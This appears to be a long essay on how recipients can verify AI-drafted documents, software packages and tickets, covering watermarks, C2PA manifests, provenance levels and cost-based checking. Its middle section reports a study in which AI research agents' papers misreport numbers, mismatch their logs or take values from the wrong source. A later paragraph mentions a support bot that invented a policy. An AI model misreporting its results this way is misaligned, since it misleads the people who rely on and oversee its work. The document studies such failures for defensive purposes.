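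Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude's mark flags text the model has only proofread, while a publisher can put out an article written entirely by AI with no label. Stan is right about publishers that qualify for the exemption, but overstates the problem for light proofreading. If Claude corrects six commas and a misspelling, nearly all the words are still the author's, and Anthropic expects the mark will often be too faint to detect. Flagging becomes a real problem when Claude polishes every sentence of a report that a person wrote.

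The opposite mistake is to take an unmarked report for human work. Suppose that agents drafted 500 of 1,000 reports, 200 of them with a model whose watermark detector the reader can use. If the reports are then lightly edited, the detector flags 66% of those 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That leaves 860 unflagged reports, of which agents drafted 365. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that an agent drafted a given report only from 50% to 42%.

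A reader who knew for certain that a person wrote the report still wouldn't know whether anyone had checked it. The lawyers in *Ayinde* put their names to papers that one of them hadn't checked, and no watermark detector would have shown that.

The organisation that issues the documents can do more with a detector than its readers can, because it also knows which documents its staff reviewed. Anthropic gives detector access to some business customers who need to check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act. A company could run the detector on everything it published last month and compare the results with its review records. It could start by asking about long reports with a strong mark and no recorded reviewer, but it would need another way to find unreviewed emails and code.

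## C2PA manifests

A C2PA manifest is a signed record of a file's origin and edits. It can record which program created the file, which model the program used and what changed afterwards. A text watermark can show that a particular company's model produced some of the wording, but almost nothing else. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which includes news organisations, device makers, online platforms and AI companies, first published the manifest format in 2021. It calls manifests "Content Credentials" in non-technical use.

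### What a manifest contains

C2PA (2026) describes the structure in its technical specification. A program that supports the standard adds a manifest to a file in four steps:

1. The program writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file, such as when and with what software someone created it.
2. It computes a hash of the file's content and adds this as another assertion, called the hard binding.
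3. It lists the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, whose certificate identifies the signer.

The recipient's software checks the signature and the hash, then checks whether the certificate comes from an accepted authority. By default, it uses the C2PA Trust List, which names authorities that issue certificates to makers of hardware and software. The certificate must also be meant for signing claims, so a company can't use the one that secures its website. If all the checks pass, the software can report the manifest as "trusted".

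In C2PA, "trusted" describes the certificate, not the content. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". A validator only establishes that the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and haven't been tampered with.

The signer doesn't vouch for everything that the hash protects. Most PDFs have an author property, which anyone can fill in. If it contains "Dr A. Novak", the hash can show that nobody has changed the name since the signing, but under the specification the signer has not asserted that Novak wrote the report. The signer vouches only for assertions that the claim lists as "created". Others are listed as "gathered", which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains as meaning that the program found them in existing data and passed them on. A recipient who wants to know what the signer vouches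 for has to check which list an assertion is in, which a simple badge wouldn't show.

### Conformance and OpenAI's certificate

C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. OpenAI had been adding manifests to its images since 2024, and on 19 May 2026 it announced that it had become a "Conforming Generator Product". OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that conformance gives other platforms a trusted way to read, preserve and pass on the company's provenance data.

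A sample result in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, lists the manifest's state as "trusted", the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" and the model as "gpt-image", along with the time of generation. A newspaper editor with this result would have good evidence that OpenAI's tools made the picture. The result does not identify who requested the picture, and OpenAI's conformance is not evidence that the picture fits the story.

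### One report and three manifests

Suppose a consultancy asks an agent for a report on hospital waiting times. The agent drafts a PDF, an analyst edits it, and the consultancy's publishing system releases it. If the agent, the analyst's editing software and the publishing system all support the C2PA standard, the released file can contain three manifests. The entries below follow the patterns in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), which explains how version 2.4 of the specification handles AI-generated files.

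| Step | What the manifest records | Who normally signs |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The drafting program created the file at 09:15, and a trained model generated all of it. The model's name and the prompt can follow. | The maker of the drafting program |
| Edit | The editing program opened the draft, and a person edited it at 11:40. | The maker of the editing program |
| Release | The publishing system opened the edited version and released it at 16:00. | The maker of the publishing system, or the consultancy if it has its own certificate |

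The analyst does not sign anything. C2PA removed the fields that identified people from the core standard in January 2024, when it introduced a trust list for hardware and software. The second manifest therefore records "humanEdits" without a name, and the label is the same whether the analyst corrected one comma or rewrote half the report. The editing program can also record which parts changed, but the manifest is valid without this information. One of C2PA's examples marks paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF's first section as the work of an AI writing assistant.

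A record of edits is also poor evidence of checking. If the analyst compared all 60 figures with the hospitals' data and found them correct, they would have nothing to edit and might not create a second manifest, but changing the title without checking anything would create one.

Programs can also record the history incorrectly. An analyst might paste in a paragraph from a chatbot, and an editing program that only registers a paste could record it as a human edit. C2PA warns that the information a system has about its starting material and later edits will "vary significantly".

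A client who receives the final PDF can't reconstruct the earlier versions either. The hash in the first manifest belongs to the agent's draft, which the client doesn't have, and the client can compare only the last manifest's hash with the released file. A later program may also remove some earlier assertions, such as a prompt that contains a patient's details. It has to record the removal, so the client can see that the prompt is missing but not what was in it. The program may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

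### Naming a person and recording a review

People and organisations can still attach their names to a file through an extension described in the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*. The analyst's software lists chosen assertions from the manifest, such as the record of the edit and the hash of the file, and the analyst signs that list with a personal credential. This signature is separate from the program maker's, and the consultancy can add its own in the same way. An earlier draft by the working group describes the purpose as documenting a named person's or organisation's role in relation to the content.

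Like any signature, the one on a C2PA manifest supports the origin premise but not the vetting premise. The working group allows a credential holder to endorse the content, but the analyst could endorse it without opening the appendix.

The nearest thing to a standard field for review is in C2PA's AI disclosure assertion. It has an optional entry called "humanOversightLevel", for which code published by Google (2026) lists three values:

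- fully_autonomous
- prompt_guided
- human_validated

C2PA describes the entry as a signal of how much people were involved in generating the content, which is not quite the same as vetting. The assertion has no dedicated field for who validated the report, how long they took, which sources they saw or whether they could have stopped the release. The head of department who approved 40 pages in ten minutes could choose the same value, "human_validated", as a pharmacist who had checked every dose.

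An organisation can define its own assertions, so the consultancy could list its reviewers and the claims each checked. Other companies' software could confirm that nobody had altered the list, but couldn't interpret the list without a shared format. Some reviewers would also have good reasons to stay out of a public record. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's documentation recognises loss of control over personal information as a possible harm.

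The oversight field is probably most useful when its value is "fully_autonomous". If the email about the bathroom heater had carried that value, and the customer's email program had displayed it, the customer would have had a reason to ask again before plugging the heater in. Checks on the email's domain could not have given that warning. But the company decides whether to fill in the field, and it has less reason to do so if it does little vetting.

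A false "human_validated" entry would at least leave evidence, because it would be signed and tied to a particular report, and a client could later ask who validated it. KPMG's statement about human oversight described what the firm expects of its people in general.

### Documents, plain text and email

C2PA's specification covers documents and source code as well as pictures. By April 2023 it included guidance on PDFs. Version 1.4, in November 2023, added formats based on ZIP files, which include modern Word documents and EPUB books. Version 2.3, dated January 2026, added plain text, and version 2.4 also covers web pages and structured text such as source code.

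A plain text file has nowhere to store a manifest apart from the text itself, so the standard encodes the manifest in invisible characters called variation selectors. Unicode, the international system for encoding text, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. They survive copying and pasting, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the page for a software library that embeds manifests this way.

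They can persist and still be useless, because the hash covers the original text:

| What a reader does | What happens to the manifest |
|---|---|
| Forwards the PDF as an attachment | It stays in the file |
| Copies a paragraph from the PDF into an email | It stays behind in the PDF |
| Copies the whole of a marked plain text | It can come along, and the hash can still match |
| Copies one paragraph of a marked plain text | It stays behind, or it comes along and no longer matches |
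| Takes a screenshot of any of these | It is lost |

Claims from KPMG's report spread in the ways listed in the second and fourth rows. When a trade journalist quotes two sentences from the report, the article includes the firm's name but not the manifest.

The method works poorly for short messages. An 8,000-byte manifest would add roughly 8,000 invisible characters to an email that may have only 900 visible ones. The check could also fail on a legitimate message if a mailing list appended a footer or a program changed the line breaks.

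Another software library, *c2pa-structured-text*, puts the manifest for source code in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. The hash stops matching as soon as a developer edits a line. The method therefore suits finished releases better than code under development, where Git already records every change.

The programs people use may not support everything the specification does. C2PA (2025) sets requirements for tools that write and check manifests but does not define how companies implement them. Everyday office and email software seems to lag well behind image tools. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) lists manifests only for images, and the company's later plan for text relies on a watermark. The libraries for text are meant for developers, so a consultancy that wants manifests on its reports may have to build the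 feature into its own publishing system. Its clients then need software that displays the manifests.

The C2PA standard allows manifests for individual objects inside a PDF, so a report's only manifest might belong to an AI-generated picture on the cover. A client who sees a Content Credentials symbol there could easily assume it applies to the text too.

### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera that included the Nikon Authenticity Service, which lets the camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a way to make the camera sign a picture it should have rejected. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), a user could combine several raw images, including one from a Z6III without C2PA, into a photo that passed the authentication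 checks.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, eight days after the release, and suspended the service. It then told registered users that it would stop issuing certificates, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company would also revoke every certificate it had issued. The feature was officially in beta.

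Revocation alone didn't solve the problem. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that a camera with the new software kept signing until it next connected to Nikon's online service. Online checking tools, which Nikon did not control, also continued to accept the pictures because the usual procedure did not check whether a certificate had been revoked, although it could have.

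Even a tool that looked up revocations could not have used signing dates to separate genuine Nikon pictures from forged ones. C2PA uses trusted time-stamps so that a manifest stays valid if the signer's certificate was good at the time of signing. When a thief steals a key on a known date, the tool can accept earlier signatures and reject later ones. But Nikon's fault had been there from the first day, so an honest photographer and a forger could have signed pictures on the same afternoon with equally good time-stamps.

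Horshack could find the fault by experimenting with a camera, but a client who receives a signed PDF can't test what else the consultancy's publishing system would sign. Fixing the software, as Nikon set out to do, would not help, because an agent with permission to publish can get an unread report signed even if the system has no fault.

Golaszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, call C2PA "a promising idea" but advise against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism and legal evidence. Their advice fits the Nikon case, where more than one company had to act to withdraw trust from a bad signature. But it doesn't justify ignoring manifests altogether. A valid manifest from a known publisher is better evidence of origin than a logo, and a failed check on an important report is a good reason to contact the publisher.

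### Stripped manifests and watermarks

The usual objection to C2PA is that anyone can remove a manifest, but manifests are also often lost by accident. OpenAI acknowledges that metadata can disappear when people upload and download a file, convert it to another format, resize it or take a screenshot. It therefore also adds a watermark to images, using Google DeepMind's SynthID. The watermark can survive some of the changes that destroy the manifest, which carries the details.

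A publisher can also keep a copy of the manifest in a public database and put a reference to it in the watermark. If the file loses its manifest, the recipient's software reads the watermark and fetches the copy. C2PA calls this link a soft binding because it still works after the file's bytes have changed.

This works well for pictures but less well for text, because editing can destroy the watermark and Anthropic's watermark can't hold a reference to a particular report.

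A publisher can instead use a fingerprint, a code computed from the content that stays similar when the content changes slightly. Someone who finds a loose paragraph could search the publisher's database for the report it came from. But tolerance of small changes is dangerous in a document. If somebody alters "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a hospital leaflet, the fingerprint may still lead to the hospital's genuine manifest. A hash, which is a hard binding, would reveal the change, so C2PA forbids using a soft binding such as a fingerprint in its place. The recipient has to fetch the original leaflet and compare the two.

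If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither a manifest nor a watermark in an image, it reports no conclusion about whether the company's tools made it, since both signals can be lost. When both are present, they may conflict, as when a report's manifest lists only human edits but its text contains a strong watermark. That mismatch is worth asking the publisher about, although the analyst may simply have pasted in a translation.

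When both signals survive and agree, the imaginary consultancy's client can see which program drafted the report on waiting times, when a person edited it and, if the consultancy signed, who released it. The client cannot tell from either signal whether the analyst ever compared the waiting times with the hospitals' own figures.

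## Where the recipient should check again

The client can check the figures in the report on waiting times by comparing some of them with the hospitals' own data, and a signature, watermark or manifest is no substitute for doing so.

| Evidence | Who released it? | Has anyone altered it? | Was AI involved? | Did someone review it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit signature | Shows whose key signed the commit | Reveals changes since signing | Only if an agent signs under its own name | No evidence | No evidence |
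| Build provenance | Shows which service built the package, and from which repository and commit | Reveals changes since the build | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Watermark | No evidence | Weak evidence, since heavy editing removes it | Good evidence if present, little if absent | No evidence | No evidence |
| C2PA manifest | Shows who signed it, often the maker of a program | Reveals changes since the last signature | Only if the programs recorded it | At most the signer's word | No evidence |
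| Statement of human review | Only the issuer's word | No evidence | Only if the statement mentions it | The issuer's word, stronger if it gives details | Indirect evidence, if the review was real |
| Direct source check | No evidence | Can reveal altered figures | No evidence | No evidence of any earlier review | Good evidence for the claims checked, if the source is right |

A direct source check means comparing a claim with the data, document or person it depends on. It usually takes the recipient more time than everything else in the table combined.

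### The wrong level for TanStack

In May 2026, CSA Labs, the Cloud Security Alliance's automated research operation, wrote in its notes that the malicious TanStack packages had SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project, which defines the levels, responded to reports like these by saying that the build platform did not meet Level 3.

Suppose a security manager reads one of the notes while deciding whether to require Level 3 from suppliers. If the manager believes that packages at that level carried malware, they may conclude that the extra protection isn't worth paying for. A signature or manifest on the PDF would show that the note came from CSA unchanged. A watermark would be evidence that a model wrote the text, which CSA's website already discloses. The packages' provenance names the build service but not its level. CSA's notice that the note had no official review is a good reason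 to be careful, but it applies equally to every sentence. To find the mistake, the manager has to look up the requirements for Level 3 and compare them with what npm and GitHub provide.

Kurmi's post for StepSecurity contained the mistake from the first day, and a copy stored on 25 November still had it. HeroDevs' *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) repeated it on 13 May, as did Pixee's *The Attestation Forged Itself* (2026) on 25 June, in a newsletter that presented the six-week-old attack as that week's news.

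CSA's notes and SLSA's reply both date from May, but anyone could have looked up the correct level without the reply. Three years earlier, in May 2023, Lewis, Simon and Skogman had described npm's new provenance feature on SLSA's blog as Build Level 2. A correction by CSA would help people who return to the notes, but not those who have already copied the level into their own documents.

A manager who searched for confirmation would have found StepSecurity, Snyk, HeroDevs and Pixee agreeing with CSA. If they took the level from one another, the five reports amount to one unchecked claim. Knowing that AI wrote CSA's note wouldn't have helped much, since a named security researcher had published the same mistake. OpenSSF (2026) recommended SLSA's analysis in its June newsletter but didn't mention the level in its summary, so only readers who followed the link would have learned of the error.

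### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, gives a general argument for checking at the point of use. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. A faulty disk, a bug in the copying program, a memory error or noise on the network can damage the file. A network that checks every message protects only against the noise. To be sure of the copy, the program has to read it back from the second disk, compute a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file) and compare it with the original's.

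Once the program does this, it no longer depends on the network's checks to get a correct copy. Those checks can still save time, because fewer copies have to be repeated.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A network there checked data on every link between machines, but a fault in one machine that relayed data swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. The swap happened after the machine had checked the incoming data and before it prepared the check for the next link, so every link check passed. Programmers had assumed that the network was reliable, and some ended up comparing their source code with old printouts by hand.

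Organisations often check only individual links in the chain that agents' work passes through. An email provider tests the domain and a build service records the commit, but between those checks a triage agent can still turn a customer's guess into a finding. The issuer also can't know every way its work will be used. A consultancy may publish an average waiting time that is fine for a newspaper article, but a hospital planning staffing needs to know whether the average is a mean or a median, because a few very long waits raise the mean. Only the hospital knows that this difference matters, so only it can complete the check.

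The comparison with file copying is imperfect because the hospital has nothing as convenient as the original's checksum to check against, and it may not even have access to the data behind the average. The end-to-end argument shows that the last check belongs with the recipient, but the recipient may not be able to make it. A recipient who can't should ask someone who can, or use the claim only where an error would do little harm.

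### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything. A check is worth making if

p × L × d > C

where p is the probability that the artifact contains an error that matters to this recipient, L is the loss if the recipient relies on it, d is the chance that the check finds the error in time, and C is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that the check saves on average.

The table applies the rule to a statistic a company wants to quote to a client, an update to a package its software depends on, and a ticket for paying a supplier into a new bank account. All the numbers are invented.

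| Check | p | L | d | Average saving | C | Worth it? | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the source of the statistic | 5% | $2,000 | 90% | $90 | $20 | Yes | 1 in 90 |
| Read all the code in the update | 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 | 50% | $12.50 | $200 | No | 1 in 1,250 |
| Wait three days before installing the update | 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 | 80% | $20 | $5 | Yes | 1 in 80,000 |
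| Phone the supplier about the payment | 1% | $40,000 | 95% | $380 | $15 | Yes | 1 in 2,500 |

Nobody knows p, but the recipient only has to judge whether it is above the error rate in the last column, C ÷ (L × d), at which the check just pays for itself. The phone call about a payment request is worth making whether one request in 100 is wrong or one in 1,000.

The same claim can need checking in one document and not in another. If the statistic were going into an internal memo where an error would cost $100, opening the source would cost $20 and save $4.50 on average. The writer could reasonably quote the figure and say they hadn't checked it.

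A poor check can seem worthwhile if the recipient ignores d. Replying to the ticket to ask whether the new bank account is correct takes almost no effort. But if a fraudster sent the ticket, the fraudster will also answer the reply, so d is close to zero.

The rule has some weaknesses. People tend to count only their own losses in L, so a journalist who repeats a wrong figure may lose little even if readers make expensive decisions based on it. C has to include the time spent on false alarms. And p can change in response to the checks. If a company phones suppliers only about payments over $5,000, fraudsters who find out will ask for $4,900, so the company should also phone about some smaller payments at random.

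### Readers who each assume an earlier check

Suppose one in ten statistics in a consultancy's agent-written reports is wrong, and nobody at the consultancy checks them. A journalist who wants to quote one of these statistics assumes the consultancy's staff catch 90% of errors. The journalist puts the chance of an error at 1%, just below the break-even rate of 1 in 90, and so doesn't check. An analyst who reads the article assumes the journalist also caught 90% of errors, and puts the chance at 0.1%. A manager who reads the analyst's paper makes the same assumption about the analyst and arrives at 0.01%.

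The true figure is 10% for every reader. Each reader applied the cost rule correctly to a wrong estimate of p, and nobody opened the source. Each repetition of the claim made the next reader ten times more confident without adding any evidence.

Chains of agents have the same problem. V and colleagues describe a developer who approves an agent's software design and never rereads it line by line. A coding agent then builds on the design, so the developer relies on it again through the code. They also report that in ChatDev and MetaGPT, where several agents develop software together, the agents pass work to one another with limited checks on its meaning.

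A reader can help stop an unchecked claim from spreading by counting only the checks they can see. Writers can help by adding a few words when they pass on a claim, such as "UBS confirmed this on 3 March" or "from the report, not checked". Agents can do the same in a ticket field or a code comment. With such a note, the analyst would have known that the journalist had not opened the source, and would have had a reason to open it.

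### Three points for checks

An organisation that receives a lot of agents' work can check it when it arrives, when someone reuses it, and before someone takes an irreversible action based on it. Most of what arrives will never matter much, so the first checks should be quick and largely automatic. Errors matter more when an employee copies a claim into a report or an engineer builds a package into a product, because the organisation's own name will go on the result. Making a payment or deleting a database may be impossible to reverse, so the organisation should check the work again first, even if it passed an earlier check.

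| | At intake | At reuse | Before an irreversible act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Record who issued it and keep any notice about its review | Open the source of each claim that goes into new work | Ask the person or organisation the claim is about |
| Software package | Check the builder and repository, and whether the build run succeeded | Wait a few days, then test the update on data with known answers | Make a backup and try the update on a copy |
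| Ticket | Keep the sender's own words next to the summary | Reproduce the fault before calling it a bug | Confirm the request through a second channel |

The check before an irreversible act has to come late enough to cover the act as it will be carried out. If a clerk confirms a supplier's bank account on Monday and an agent updates the supplier's record on Tuesday, the confirmation is little evidence that Wednesday's payment will go to the right account.

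### Tracing a number in a document

A recipient can find a number in its source and still not know whether the claim is right. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) examined this problem in papers written by AI research agents. The papers came from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's publishers released the agents' code, logs and result files, so outsiders could look for the experiment behind each number.

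An AI judge assessed all 135 papers and passed only 21 on research integrity. The failures seldom involved obvious cheating. The judge found numbers typed directly into the code instead of computed in 1% of the cases where it looked for them, but mismatches between the paper and the code in 52%. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that weren't results, such as settings the agent had chosen. The other 211 broke down like this:

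| What the files showed | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The value, for the quantity the paper described | 158 |
| The value, but only for something else | 47 |
| No source for the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from the wrong place. The sample deliberately included many numbers that software had been able to trace, and the share was 81% after correcting for this. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was supposed to beat. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing work, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken.

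Someone who searched the files for 1.57 would have found it and might have been satisfied. The researchers tested this kind of search and found that it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. They also changed numbers by seven in the last decimal place, so that they were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered values still matched something. An agent's result files can contain thousands of numbers, so a chance match is likely.

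Their own checker also looks at the words around each number:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that equals the number after rounding.
2. It compares the words in the paper around the number with the words that label the entry. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(A × B), where A is the number of different words around the claim and B is the number of different words in the two places combined.
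3. It repeats this for ten decoys, which are the same claim with a slightly different number. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

One paper reported that a "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38 that no decoy reached, and certified the number. A second claim gave a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a setting with a score of only 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it. A human annotator also labeled the number as coming from the wrong source.

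Of the 85 labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable. But it certifies only about a quarter of all numbers. In the sample that the researchers kept back for the final test, an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers were also traceable. A company that rejected every uncertified number would therefore reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones. It should send the uncertified numbers to a person instead.

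The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 from the wrong source. On claims not used to tune the methods, the checker and the model both accepted 52 numbers, 51 of them traceable. A company with access to an agent's files could let through the numbers that both methods accept and have someone check the rest.

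The labels are somewhat uncertain. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The second annotator was one of the paper's authors. All the papers reported computational research, so the proportions may differ in a market report.

Someone who spot-checks a report should include a few numbers from the middle of a table, because checking only the most prominent ones may not be enough. The AI judge applied an average of about 2.4 traceability criteria to each paper, and an agent running on Opus 5.5 did well on them. But the checker could certify only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 63% for an OpenAI agent with a similar integrity score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge verified the headline figures and missed the rest.

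Most recipients of a consultancy's report have no result files to search, but they can check whether a cited source supports the claim. If the report cites a survey for the percentage of chief executives who hold some view, the survey supports that claim only if it asked the question the report describes, in the same year and of the same people.

### Delays and alerts for software

Software is easier to check at intake because programs can do most of the checking. Requiring a particular builder, as SLSA advises, catches packages built outside the project's normal process, though it would not have caught the TanStack packages.

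A stricter rule could require a builder that meets Level 3. The company would then have to find out which level each builder actually reaches, and the security reports on TanStack show how easily people get this wrong. The rule would also reject every npm package whose only provenance is the built-in kind, including harmless ones. It is more realistic for a few packages that handle passwords or payments than for all of a company's software.

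Waiting takes less work than checking again. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing an ordinary update. StepSecurity reported the TanStack attack on the day it happened, so a company that waited three days would have had the warning before updating. Security fixes are exempt from the delay. Each day spent waiting for a fix leaves a known hole open, so C in the cost rule can easily exceed the saving.

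A delay only helps if somebody examines the release in the meantime. If every user waited three days and nobody else looked, they would all install the malware on the fourth day. Security companies do scan new packages as they appear, and StepSecurity's scanner found the TanStack attack this way.

GitHub also uses delays against stolen accounts. If someone changes the email address of a high-impact npm account or logs in with a recovery code, the account can't publish for 72 hours. Version 12 of npm also stops packages from running their own scripts during installation unless the user approves them. This makes installation less dangerous and leaves more time to check a package before its code runs.

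The third measure is the alert on packages published from failed build runs, which could have exposed the TanStack attack early. The project is best placed to set it up, but users of a public project can also look up a run's result, because the package's provenance identifies the run. Their software could then hold back any release from a failed run until someone had asked the project about it.

None of these measures would stop version 3.2 of the date package, which turned birth dates in 1931 into dates in 2031. The right service built it in a successful run, and three days might pass without anyone noticing the mistake. A hospital that uses the package could catch the mistake by testing every update on a file of 20 invented patients with known birth dates. The hospital has many patients in their nineties, a case the package's developers might never think to test.

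### Confirming a request through a second channel

A ticket that asks for a payment to a new bank account might come from the supplier, a fraudster or an agent that misread an invoice. The clerk who handles it should call the supplier on a number from the contract or an earlier invoice, not one from the ticket, because whoever wrote the ticket chose that number.

The call works best if the clerk asks an open question, such as "Which account should we use from now on?", because the supplier then has to look up the answer. A busy person may just say yes to "Is it the account ending in 4471?" The clerk also needs to reach someone who knows the correct account. The call is independent of the request only if the same mistake or the same attacker is unlikely to affect both. If the supplier's agent wrote the request and another agent answers the supplier's phone using the same faulty record, the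 second answer will agree with the first and add very little evidence.

Users of the coding tool Cursor who received the invented login policy had a similar difficulty, because asking customer support again might have brought another answer from the same bot. They would have done better to check the published subscription terms or ask a named employee.

Recipients should also check requests from inside their own organisation. Suppose a database agent receives a ticket in a manager's name to delete last year's customer records. The manager's agent may have created the ticket after misunderstanding a remark in a meeting. Before deleting anything, the database agent can tell the manager, outside the ticket system, what it will delete: "This will permanently delete 48,210 customer records from 2025." A manager who wanted to remove duplicates will notice the number. If the message is only "Approve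 ticket #5310?", the manager has nothing to compare with what they meant.

Some employees hesitate to question a request from a director or a long-standing customer. If the rule requires a phone call for every payment above a certain amount and every change of bank account, the call doesn't look like an accusation.

Confirmation can fail even when the supplier's real employee replies, because that employee may be dishonest or have the wrong account number. A manager who receives 50 confirmation messages a day will start approving them unread, so an organisation should require confirmation only for acts it can't reverse.

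### If everyone has to check everything

A critic could say that this checking defeats the purpose of institutions. People rely on a statistics office so that they don't have to collect prices themselves. If 1,000 readers each spend 15 minutes checking the same figure, that takes 250 hours for work one competent employee of the office could have done in an afternoon. Many readers would also check badly, and an amateur who compares an inflation estimate with the wrong table may "correct" a figure that was right.

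The critic is right about universal checking, but the cost rule doesn't require it. An institution's name still matters because it affects p, the probability of an error. Suppose a statistics office has a measured error rate of 0.5%, or 1 in 200. That is below the break-even rate of 1 in 90 for quoting a statistic, so the reader in the earlier example can use the office's figures without checking them. But it is far above the 1 in 2,500 for the payment, so a company should still phone its supplier about a new bank account, however respectable the supplier is. Readers rely on a good name mostly for everyday uses, and for those they can skip most checks.

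Readers can also share the checking by sampling. If 1,000 people use a report and each has a 1% chance of checking a given claim, about ten will check it, and the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This helps the other 990 only if those who find an error report it and the publisher corrects it where others will see it. Sampling works much less well for obscure documents. With 50 readers, the chance that nobody checks the claim is 61%.

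A shared verifier can do the job more systematically. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) is about images (packaged programs) for Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across many machines. The project has signed its images for years, but a signature shows only that an image went through the official release process. To check how images were built, users need to know the expected builder, signing identity and source repository for every project whose images they use. In practice, few people do this check, so the community turned to signed verification summaries from a shared verifier. Users of a summary have to trust the verifier, so it helps if outsiders occasionally repeat a few of its checks.

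Checking the content of documents for many readers at once is slower, and it is often unclear who should pay for it. GPTZero investigated KPMG's report at no cost to the report's readers, but it had a commercial interest in doing so because it sold a citation checker.
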